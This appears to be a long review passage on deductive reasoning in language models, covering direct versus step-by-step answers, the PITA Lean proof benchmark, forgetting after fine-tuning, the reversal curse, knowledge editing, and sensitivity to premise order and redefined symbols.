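Up to the trained depth of 6, direct answers are about as accurate as written reasoning. This is an advance on the 2022 result because the test puzzles come from a generator that the network never saw in training. Beyond depth 6, written reasoning is more accurate, with one exception. On rule-first puzzles with up to 60 statements, the 128-layer network scored 88.9% directly and 81.0% with written steps, partly because written reasoning had weakened on these larger puzzles.

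Eight layers are enough for depth 6 in the construction with hand-set weights, but trained networks needed 48 for direct answers to come within one percentage point of written ones at every depth on the label-first puzzles. Extra layers made no difference without the combined objective, and a 16-layer network trained on direct answers alone performed close to chance. Vompa and Tammet do not know why training needs so many more layers than the construction requires.

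A network that applied one layer eight times did better than one with eight separate layers, scoring 95.9% against 89.1% on the label-first puzzles. Forward chaining repeats the same operation, so a network that repeats the same layer may be easier to train for it. But this network, too, lost its advantage beyond depth 6.

Vompa and Tammet sorted the errors in written derivations into conclusions that did not follow and conclusions that the network had failed to draw. Unsupported conclusions were more common without paired puzzles, while the two kinds of error were about equally common with paired puzzles. They also tried reinforcement learning on the rule-first puzzles, rewarding correct answers and in some runs correct steps. One method left accuracy on the other generators about the same, and another made it worse as the depth increased.

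All of these networks were tiny, with about 2.2 million parameters in the 8-layer version, and their inputs were at most 1,024 tokens long. Vompa and Tammet also gave the same kinds of puzzle to several ordinary pre-trained open models with about 30 billion parameters. The prompt explained forward chaining, and the models had no special training on the task.

When these models had to answer directly, their accuracy on the label-first puzzles was near 50% from depth 2 upwards. They did somewhat better on the rule-first puzzles, but still scored below 70% past depth 2. With written reasoning, Qwen 3, a model from 2025, stayed above 90% on both. The same model, with the same weights, could therefore solve the puzzles step by step but not in one pass. Much larger models might do better when answering directly, but Vompa and Tammet did not test them.

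### Longer proofs in Lean

Written reasoning does better than direct answers in all of these results, and it has a theoretical advantage too. But Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found a setting in which it did much worse. They built PITA, a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic. Each statement is written in the language of the proof checker Lean and comes with a proof or a failed search for one.

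A PITA puzzle includes its facts and rules in the statement to be judged, as in "if Mira is a student, and students get a card, then Mira gets a card". The statement is true if it holds whatever the facts about Mira are, and false otherwise. "Or" may occur anywhere, so the logic is richer than that of Horn rules. The program that writes the proofs tries its options in a fixed order, and when it reaches a dead end, it records the failure and backs up. If every option fails, it labels the statement false.

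Tong and his co-authors fine-tuned three families of pre-trained models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They trained some models to output only the verdict and others to write out the whole proof search first. They trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median for their type and tested on statements with longer proofs.

The paper predicts that two properties of a task, breadth and depth, will matter. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, counting those that differ only in variable names as the same. Depth is the number of distinct stages in the proof search, including dead ends, so it is closer to the total number of steps than to proof depth in the usual sense. The title compares a broad, shallow task to a round loaf and a narrow, deep one to a baguette.

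They tested four types of statement. The table shows average accuracy for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model they could train on each type, which had 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole statements and 32 billion for the rest.

| Type of statement | Shape | Direct | Written proof | Written proofs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any mixture of "and", "or" and "if" | broad, shallow | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
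| "if" only | broad, shallow | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| is p in this list of alternatives? | narrow, deep | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| pigeonhole problems | narrow, very deep | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

In a pigeonhole problem, the task is to decide whether some hole must hold two pigeons, given which holes each pigeon may use. The length of the proofs can grow exponentially with the numbers of pigeons and holes. On these problems, the models that wrote proofs scored up to 50 percentage points lower than those that answered directly.

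The last column shows much of the reason. In about half of the pigeonhole tests, the model reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a verdict, which Tong and colleagues counted as an error. Even when the proof-writing models did reach a verdict, they recognised on average 57.9% of the false statements, while the direct models recognised 80.9%.

### How far the reversal goes

Some of the gaps are due as much to the data as to reasoning. Among the "if"-only statements, 99% of those used for training are true, but only 14.3% of those in the test are. A direct model that had learned to answer "true" to nearly everything would do very badly on the test, and this seems to explain its score of 34.8%. When Tong and colleagues gave true and false statements equal weight, direct answers scored 59.1% and written proofs scored between 66.6% and 69.6%. The second score is a range because some runs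 gave no verdict, and the records do not show whether the statements in those runs were true. Written proofs still score higher, but their lead shrinks from 42 points to about 10 at most.

On the pigeonhole problems, direct answers are still well ahead after the same adjustment, at 90.5% against at most 59.4%. The adjustment matters here because 86.8% of the test statements are false, so a program that always answered "false" would have beaten both kinds of model on plain accuracy. The direct models recognised every true statement, so they were not simply answering "false" each time.

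It is still unclear whether the models were deducing anything. The 51,000 pigeonhole statements come from only 36 underlying problems, with the brackets placed in every possible way. Moving the brackets changes the proof search, and so its length, but not the answer. Presumably a problem from the training data could appear in the test with its brackets moved, and a model that recognised it could answer without a proof. The list problems are easy because the answer depends only on whether p appears among the alternatives, which attention can find in a single lookup, even though the formal proof has to work through them one by one.

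Tong and colleagues considered whether the proof-writing models had simply received more training signal, since a proof contains many more tokens than a verdict. They took models that had already learned to write proofs and continued training them on either verdicts alone or more proofs, with about the same amount of extra text in each case. The ranking of the two methods on each kind of problem stayed the same. Median accuracy on the mixed statements was 69% for verdicts and 82% for proofs, while on the pigeonhole problems it was 48% for verdicts and 2% for proofs. The size of the pigeonhole gap is uncertain because those runs used a very small model and varied a great deal.

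They also used Lean to check the written proofs for 100 test statements of each type, with one 7-billion-parameter model per type. Only 39% of the correct verdicts on "if"-only statements followed a search that was valid throughout, compared with 83.7% on the mixed statements. In the pigeonhole sample, none of the proofs that ended in "true" was valid. Scores based on the verdict alone therefore overstate how well these models carried out the steps.

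### A one-layer model of the trade-off

To test whether the reversal was peculiar to PITA, Tong and colleagues built a much simpler task. Symbols are arranged in separate chains, and the network must decide whether one symbol leads to another. In training, symbols in a "yes" pair are at most a fixed distance apart, and the test pairs are further apart. Symbols in a "no" pair come from different chains. The direct network receives only the two symbols. The other writes out every symbol in the second symbol's chain before it answers, so it only has to check whether the first symbol is among them. Both are single-layer transformers.

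As the number of chains B grows, the direct network's accuracy on distant pairs falls roughly in proportion to 1/B². With more chains, each symbol appears in more kinds of "no" pairs during training, which biases the network towards answering "no". Training includes no distant pairs with the answer "yes" to counter this bias. The network that writes out the chain avoids the bias, and its accuracy does not fall as B increases, because the list for a distant pair contains the same symbols as the list for some close pair from training.

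Longer chains favour the direct network. The longest chain it can handle grows in proportion to its width H, the number of values that represent each token, while the other network's grows only with √H. To handle chains twice as long, the direct network needs to be twice as wide and the other one four times as wide. The other network needs more width because it in effect averages everything it has read. A "yes" differs from a "no" only in that one symbol occurs twice in a long list, and the longer the list, the less this repetition affects the average. For a chain of length D, the derived upper limit on its accuracy is about ½ plus a term proportional to √H/D, so the limit falls towards the level of guessing as D grows.

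Larger transformers can attend far more selectively, so the calculation does not directly apply to them. Tong and colleagues offer the calculation as evidence that the trade-off can arise outside PITA, and they note that the large models mostly failed in a different way, by not finishing.

### Limits of the PITA comparison

The proofs in PITA are formal search records, so the results may not hold for reasoning in ordinary prose. A person solving a pigeonhole problem, for example, would count the pigeons and the holes instead of writing out an exponentially long search. Every model also learned from fixed proofs written by a program. Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning on steps they write themselves, and they may learn to skip dead ends or to stop in time, which the PITA models had little chance to do.

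The authors add that all their tasks have yes-or-no answers, and that longer proofs are only one way a test can differ from training. They also cannot separate the effects of breadth and depth from those of other differences among the four types of statement, including vocabulary, length in tokens and the order in which the proof search tries its options.

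## Fine-tuning on deduction and the loss of stored facts

Fine-tuning a model on deduction changes the same weights that hold its stored knowledge. The experiments with invented rules tested only the puzzles, so they could not measure how much of that knowledge the models lost. In 2022, Yuan and colleagues tested both deduction and stored knowledge in BERT and similar models. After fine-tuning on simple deductions about everyday things, BERT scored nearly perfectly, but rewording the problems undid much of the gain. The fine-tuned models also often failed to complete ordinary sentences about the world.

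### Deductions about ravens and birds

A typical problem has the premises "A bird can fly" and "A raven is a bird", which together imply that a raven can fly. Solving it takes one rule application, like a depth-1 question in RuleTaker, but the problem uses real words that appeared many times in BERT's pre-training data.

Most of the problems came from Leap of Thought, a data set that Alon Talmor and others generated in 2020 from three databases of general knowledge. It has 30,906 training examples and 1,289 test examples, each with distractors, which are similar facts that don't help. Yuan and colleagues built a second set of 4,124 training examples and 314 test examples from WikiData, a public database of facts about people, places and things. No test answer in this second set is also an answer in its training data, so a model can't do well by remembering which words tend to be right.

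They trained BERT in three ways:

- Classification: the model reads the premises and a conclusion, and labels the conclusion true or false.
- Masked-word training: a program hides 15% of the tokens at random and the model fills them in. BERT learned this way in pre-training, but here the text consists of deduction problems.
- Cloze training: the program hides only the answer, as in "A ___ can fly", and the model fills it in.

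Before this training, BERT's top guess was the expected word for 13.15% of the Leap of Thought questions. Masked-word training raised the figure to 98.36% and cloze training to 99.73%. The classifier labelled 94.72% of conclusions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Synonyms, paraphrases and "not"

The researchers then reworded the test premises while trying to keep their meaning. In one version, a program replaced each word, with a probability of one half, with a random synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. For example, "A fowl can fly. A raven is a fowl" still implies that a raven can fly. In two other versions, automatic paraphrasers rewrote the premises, for instance as "A bird is able to fly. A raven is a bird species." The two paraphrasers were PEGASUS, a general paraphrasing model, and SD-Paraphrasing, which is designed to vary the sentence structure. The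 table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's top guess was the expected word.

| Premises | Leap of Thought: before training | Masked-word | Cloze | WikiData: before training | Masked-word | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 13.15 | 98.36 | 99.73 | 27.07 | 99.04 | 100.00 |
| synonyms | 20.00 | 64.38 | 64.66 | 15.29 | 61.78 | 62.42 |
| PEGASUS | 11.79 | 64.66 | 50.96 | 16.88 | 49.36 | 51.27 |
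| SD-Paraphrasing | 5.75 | 9.32 | 0.55 | 16.56 | 27.39 | 31.21 |

With SD-Paraphrasing, the cloze-trained model did worse on Leap of Thought than BERT had done with no training on deduction at all.

Some of this drop is probably due to the scoring, which accepts only one word. If the program replaces "raven" itself in the premises, a model that deduces correctly and answers with the new word gets no credit. A random synonym may also belong to a different sense of the word, so the conclusion no longer follows. The classifier, which does not have to produce a word, lost less, scoring 84.48% with synonyms, 83.86% with PEGASUS and 71.14% with SD-Paraphrasing. But guessing would score 50%, so SD-Paraphrasing still removed about half of the classifier's gain over chance.

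The results on negation are harder to dismiss. The premises stay the same, but the question becomes "A ___ cannot fly", so "raven" is wrong. On Leap of Thought, BERT originally gave the un-negated answer to 18.63% of these questions. It did so for 98.36% after masked-word training and 99.73% after cloze training. These percentages are exactly the same as for the original questions, as if "not" had made no difference. On WikiData, the figures were 98.73% after masked-word training and 100% after cloze training.

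In one Leap of Thought problem, the premises are that a perry is an alcohol, that alcohol can burn and that a tree cannot. The model must name what cannot burn. BERT answered "tree" before cloze training, but "perry" afterwards, with a probability of 0.9999. The cloze questions all came from true conclusions, and in the examples the answer is the particular thing described in the premises. A model could therefore score well by always naming that thing, a shortcut like those found in SimpleLogic.

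The classifier made the same mistake. It kept calling the negated conclusions true, so it was right on only 9.34% of them. The best of the five pre-trained models turned into classifiers, a large RoBERTa, reached 35.85%, still worse than guessing.

### What happened to the stored facts

To see how the training had affected stored knowledge, Yuan and colleagues collected sentences they called anchors. For each answer word, they searched Wikipedia for the ten best-matching sentences, replaced the word with a narrower or broader term, and kept the original sentence only if Wikipedia had nothing close to the altered version. "The bird species is decreasing" is one anchor, because a model that has learned to treat ravens as birds should still not write "raven" in place of "bird". The models had to fill in the hidden word, and training on deduction should not have changed their answers.

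On Leap of Thought, the model trained on masked words recovered the hidden word in 23.34% of the anchors, and the cloze-trained model in 6.27%. On WikiData, the figures were 65.7% and 41.32%. BERT originally completed "a flea is a parasitic ___" with "insect", but answered "substance" after masked-word training and "drone" after cloze training. Both trained models still completed "Firefox is a web ___" with "browser", but the cloze-trained model's probability for that word was 0.32, down from 0.91. A larger BERT did no better, with its cloze-trained version recovering 1.45% of the words on Leap of Thought.

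These anchors test facts that BERT learned in pre-training, not facts that a model infers while solving a problem, because an anchor has no premises to deduce anything from.

The loss is large, but it is hard to say how much of it is knowledge erased from the weights. Many anchors have more than one good completion. For example, a flea is both a parasitic animal and a parasitic insect. The training also taught the models to look for the missing word in the preceding premises, but anchors have no premises, so part of the drop could come from this habit hiding knowledge the models still have. The smaller loss on WikiData may reflect less training, since that dataset is much smaller.

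The study covered only encoder models such as BERT, and only English questions with single-token answers. Yuan and colleagues chose encoders because a program can score their answers reliably, and left models that generate text, such as GPT-3, for later work. They acknowledged that some of the automatically generated statements in the data were nonsensical. To reduce forgetting, they suggested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, but they did not test this.

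### Forgetting in more recent models

Newer models lose much less when developers train them to reason. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 open models, mainly from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with the versions they were trained from. On 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training but wrongly afterwards. An average score would hide these losses, since a model that forgets one president and learns another scores the same.

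Harmon and colleagues also corrected for lucky guesses. If a model doesn't know the answer to a question with k options, it picks the right one with probability 1/k. A model that scores 80% with four options has guessed right on about 7% of the questions. If it scores 70% after further training, chance alone would turn about 2% of the questions from right to wrong, so they subtracted that from the count.

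Reasoning training on base models, which have only been pre-trained, brought large gains in mathematics and logic. It caused little forgetting overall, but losses were moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. In models that already followed instructions, further reasoning training on small data sets caused very little forgetting. Results with large data sets varied. Models trained only on code forgot a lot, while those trained on a mixture of subjects forgot less.

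Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format. Several code-trained models put their answers inside Python programs, or replied with a number when the question asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure can count knowledge as lost when the test merely failed to elicit it. All the models they tested are from 2024 and 2025. The same comparison on the strongest closed models would require earlier versions, which developers generally do not release.

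Their results suggest that the heavy losses in BERT had much to do with how narrow its training was. Another experiment suggests that the lack of reasoning steps may also have contributed. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on new mathematics problems and then retested them on older mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks. Training on bare answers did the most damage, worked solutions from another company's model did less, and solutions close to what the model itself would write did the least. Cloze training on "A ___ can fly" also uses bare answers. However, the older benchmarks test skills more than facts, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about stored knowledge.

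*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) tracked a model during reinforcement learning. The model's written reasoning first grew longer and then shortened. Once it began to shorten, the model's accuracy on subjects outside the training data fell rapidly, and it kept falling as training continued.

Mixing general data into the training is the best-supported remedy. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, lost general knowledge during reasoning training. Replaying general data during fine-tuning preserved that knowledge and, combined with a method for rebalancing the objectives, also improved reasoning. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training is less promising, since Harmon and colleagues found no reliable benefit from it.

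The evidence on adapters is thinner. An adapter leaves the original weights untouched, so removing it restores the old model exactly. But the model may fail to produce its old facts while the adapter is active, which is when it would need to deduce and remember at once. Adapters can also be fragile. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) traces this fragility in a reasoning adapter to repeated solutions in its training data.

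### Deducing from facts in the weights

The premises of a Leap of Thought problem are in the input. People also deduce from facts they remember. For example, someone who knows Mira's age can apply a rule about youth cards without looking up her age. A language model can do the same only if it can use its stored knowledge as premises.

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested this by training BERT from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They built a separate corpus for each of six rules. The training data contained enough complete examples to learn the rule from, along with premises whose conclusions they had held back. At test time the model had to produce these conclusions without seeing the premises again. The facts used artificial names, but the examples in the table are everyday equivalents.

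| Rule | Example | Correct on held-back facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.40 |
| Equivalence | a bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.28 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.21 |
| Implication | a dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.53 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.54 |
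| Composition | tigers are faster than sheep and sheep than snails, so tigers are faster than snails | 0.01 |

Composition is the only rule here that joins two stored facts, and the model failed on it almost completely. It learned the rule after the researchers added facts that gave the names more meaning.

The high score for symmetry is also misleading. The model treated every relation as symmetric, even when the data gave no evidence of symmetry. When Kassner and colleagues added relations that were clearly not symmetric, the model classified them correctly in only 14.85% of the held-back cases. It would infer from "Mira teaches Omar" that Omar teaches Mira. A test that contains only valid applications of a rule can't detect this error.

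### The reversal curse

GPT-type models, which predict the next word, have the opposite problem with reversed facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The name always came first for some people, and the description always came first for others. They then tested the largest GPT-3 with new questions in both directions.

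| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The model could name the composer of a piece if the training sentences had started with the piece, but not if they had started with the composer. In the second case, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra facts stated in both orders made no difference.

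The models could still make the inference. When Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt and asked for its reverse, GPT-3 answered correctly nearly 100% of the time at every size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The failure therefore comes from training, which stored the fact in a form that worked in only one direction.

They found a similar gap in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This result is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal private information.

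BERT's good scores on symmetry and GPT-3's failure on reversals probably have the same cause. Masked-word training sometimes hides "Barack" in "Barack married Michelle", so BERT learns to predict the first name from the second. GPT-3's next-word training only teaches it to predict the second from the first. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Next-word training gave almost no correct reversals, while masked-word training gave 86.4% on the fictitious celebrities. When masked-word training never hid the first item of a fact, accuracy on reversals fell to 0%. Their measurements of the network's internal activity suggest that it stores "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries, so the training had apparently added a second fact rather than a general ability to reverse facts.

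Other changes to the training data also help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used a data recipe that needs less compute and raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversals from near zero to 50%. But a model shouldn't reverse every statement, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, if Mira is a student, a student isn't necessarily Mira.

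The reversal curse is much milder in large models from 2025. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage with it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Written reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. This also supports a cautious reading of the BERT anchors.

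### Whether new facts spread to their consequences

The simplest consequence of a fact is its reversal. A developer who teaches a model a new fact usually wants the model to infer the other consequences too. The model can often do this when the fact is in its prompt, but not when the fact is stored only in its weights.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one experiment, the model received pairs of statements with made-up words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to state how troff relate to yomp. It did somewhat better than chance after fine-tuning on the statements, and much better when they were in the prompt.

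They then had a model read the training statements in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. This largely closed the gap, and in many tests the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one. In effect, the model did some forward chaining before training, so that training stored the derived facts along with the given ones. The method can only store the consequences that the model writes down. Questions about categories with only one fact in the training data remained difficult.

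Rules behave much like facts in this respect. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) tests models on 75 invented news items, with five questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more usually answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. When the larger models were fine-tuned on questions and answers they had written about the news, their accuracy in mathematics and coding came close to their accuracy with the news in the prompt.

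Almost all of the learning disappeared when each training example began with the news item itself. Park and colleagues think this happens because the model can already predict the answer from the news item, which leaves little to learn. Textbooks often state a definition and then apply it, so the same effect could weaken what models learn from them.

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact by adjusting a small part of the weights. The edit should also change some neighbouring facts and leave others unchanged. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an edit that moves a football player to another club. Everything that depends on the club should change, but the player's nationality should not.

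In practice, edited facts often fail to combine with others. A question about the city where the player's club is based takes two steps, from player to club and from club to city. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested ROME, a widely used editing method, on such questions. An edit in the later layers can come too late, because those layers lack the intermediate result that the second step needs. Repeating the edit at several layers nearly doubled accuracy, raising it by at least 15.5 percentage points, but only to roughly a third. It also made the change less specific and the model's language less natural.

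*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) offers a related explanation, that the rest of the network still follows the paths that served the old fact. Some methods therefore train the model on multi-step questions that use the new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 were better at inferring the consequences of new knowledge when they learned it through background stories than as isolated facts. New remedies for the "two-hop curse" were still appearing in November 2026, including *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026).

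The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and put the changed facts in the prompt. This makes updates easy to add and remove, but it requires maintaining a store of them and finding the relevant ones for each question. The extra text can also interfere with unrelated questions, as happened in the background-stories experiments.

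## Prompted models: wording, order and unfamiliar rules

When the rules are in the prompt, an experimenter can give a model the same problem twice, changing only one logically irrelevant feature, such as the order of the rules or the names of the things they describe. If the answers differ, something besides deduction affected at least one of them. Researchers have run such tests since 2022. Some, but not all, of the effects they found have shrunk a great deal in newer models.

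### Made-up categories

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, tested whether GPT-3 could reason deductively when it had no relevant facts to recall. Their program, PrOntoQA, generates a chain of categories in which each belongs to the next, and some categories also have a property. Most problems use invented category names such as "wumpus". A problem with real names might state that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are not herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals, then ask whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. The prompt included eight solved problems with every step written out.

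All the sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program could translate each line of the model's written reasoning back into logic. The program then checked whether the step followed from earlier ones and whether it belonged to the proof. "Fae is a mammal" follows from the premises but doesn't help settle whether Fae is herbivorous. Saparov and He call a step like this misleading.

In September 2022, only the largest InstructGPT model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of its steps were valid, but its accuracy fell to chance when the premises came in the reverse of the order the proof needed. The model applied rules well but chose badly when several applied. In the failed proofs, the first departure from the correct path was far more often a misleading step than an invalid one.

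Misleading steps do no harm if the model later returns to the rules it skipped, as forward chaining does. InstructGPT tended to continue down the branch it had chosen, and the further it went, the less likely it was to come back. This pattern did not change when Saparov and He used a prompt with worked examples of backing out of dead ends, or when they took the most common answer from several attempts.

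PrOntoQA uses only one form of deduction, for example inferring "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples*, by Saparov and other researchers in 2023, added further forms and asked for proofs unlike those in the prompt. The models could combine several forms in one proof, but they struggled with proofs longer than the examples. They also needed to see an example of proof by cases or proof by contradiction before they could produce one. Both start from a supposition instead of a given fact.

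Reasoning models can make many false starts before they answer, which suits problems with dead ends. Qwen 3's high scores with written reasoning in Vompa and Tammet's tests fit this. However, those scores are based only on final answers, so they are not directly comparable with PrOntoQA results based on checked proofs.

### The order of the rules

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, studied the effect of order in more detail. They used SimpleLogic-type puzzles in which every statement was provable, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole written proof was valid. Each puzzle appeared with its rules in five orders, ranging from the order in which forward chaining would use them to the reverse. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs for puzzles that contain only the 12 rules needed for the proof.

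| Model | Proof order | Closer to proof order | Random | Closer to reverse | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best with the rules in proof order. They tended to apply the rules in the order given, and when the next rule needed a fact they had not yet derived, they often invented it. On Mira's fare policy, a model doing this would read Rule 2 first and write that she holds a youth card because Rule 2 requires one. For PaLM 2-L, the share of answers with an invented fact rose from 8.5% in proof order to 30% in reverse order. GPT-4-turbo did better with the exact reverse than with a partial shuffle, perhaps because the reverse order suits backward chaining.

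Chen and colleagues checked whether the position of the relevant rules mattered as well as their order. They added ten irrelevant rules to puzzles that needed eight rules, and put the relevant ones at the beginning, middle or end. Wherever the relevant rules were placed, PaLM 2-L scored 67% or 68% when they were in proof order and about 45% when they were shuffled.

The same researchers also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills while getting home and then spends half of what remains. If the problem mentions the loss last, a model may subtract the ten bills after halving the money instead of before. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original problems to 85.0% on the reordered ones. This drop overstates the effect of an ordinary reshuffle, because the researchers searched for orders that made a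 model fail and kept those that left the correct answer unchanged.

Order matters less for people on problems this simple. In the psychological studies that Chen and colleagues review, people prefer premises in an order that lets them draw each conclusion immediately. Order affected their success on "if P then Q; not Q; so not P", but not on "if P then Q; P; so Q", the only form in these puzzles. For language models, the architecture may be one cause. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which favours some orders regardless of the training data. Vompa and Tammet's small networks did better when they could read a puzzle in both directions, which fits this explanation.

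By 2026, the effect of premise order had almost disappeared in some tests. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers problems about which things are in front of or behind others. Reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Completely rewriting the premises lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. One such change turns "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", which means the same thing. Rewording therefore still affects GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, as it did BERT. Negation also matters. Qwen3.5-27B's agreement between two versions of a problem was 75.2% when only the sentence structure differed, and 60.2% when one version used negation.

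The order of conditions still affects reasoning models on satisfiability problems, where they must decide whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compared the order in which a program generated the conditions with a random order. The difference was statistically significant for every family of problems, though not necessarily large. In one family, shuffling helped. The original order placed related conditions side by side, which could suggest a structure the problem did not have, and the models may have committed to it too early.

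### Conclusions that clash with common knowledge

If all birds can fly and penguins are birds, it follows that penguins can fly. This deduction is valid, but its conclusion is false. People tend to reject such arguments and to accept invalid ones with believable conclusions. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

Saparov and He tested InstructGPT on proofs about true categories, false ones such as "All mammals are cats", and invented ones. It did about as well on the false categories as on the invented ones, or slightly worse. It did much better on the true ones, where its accuracy did not fall as proofs grew from three steps to five, because it could skip steps using what it already knew. High scores on true premises therefore partly reflect recall.

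*Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2024) compared models with people on three kinds of problem, including arguments of the penguin type. Both groups were more accurate when everyday knowledge agreed with the logic. Song and colleagues list two explanations for such biases that do not depend on the architecture. The training text contains its writers' errors, and later training on human ratings can strengthen biases that the raters share. They add that a bias removed in one setting often returns in another.

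Neither experiment included models from 2025 or 2026. More recent evidence comes from tests with computer programs, where a rule in the prompt can contradict something a model has seen millions of times.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short programs in a cut-down version of C, together with formal rules defining what each operation does, and asked them to work out the final values of the variables. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" subtracted, "−" added and "<" meant "greater than". In another, the operations kept their ordinary meanings but were written with rare letters from the Caucasian Albanian script.

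Both conditions test whether a model follows the rules in its prompt. A model that reads the swapped symbols in their usual sense gets a definite wrong answer, while the unknown letters have no usual sense to apply. The researchers first checked that the models could read the notation by asking them to match each rule with a plain description from a list of five, and most did so almost perfectly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 162 programs adapted by hand from coding problems, with a median length of 19 lines.

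| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, told to reason in steps | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

QwQ 32B could clearly apply rules that it found only in the prompt, since it scored 86% with unknown letters. But it scored only 7% with familiar symbols whose meanings had been swapped. The scores also depended on how the rules were written. Those above are for rules that split each operation into very small steps. With a coarser notation for the same language, QwQ's score on the swapped symbols rose to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%.

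The effect almost disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs but returned on longer ones. A random code generator produced the third set of programs, which had a median length of 794 lines and deeply nested loops and conditions. On these, Gemini scored 69% with ordinary rules, 39% with swapped meanings and 47% with new symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 17% and 23%. Here the new symbols lowered scores nearly as much as the swapped meanings did, so habit can't be the whole explanation. Length may be part of it, since the new symbols roughly double the number of tokens in these programs.

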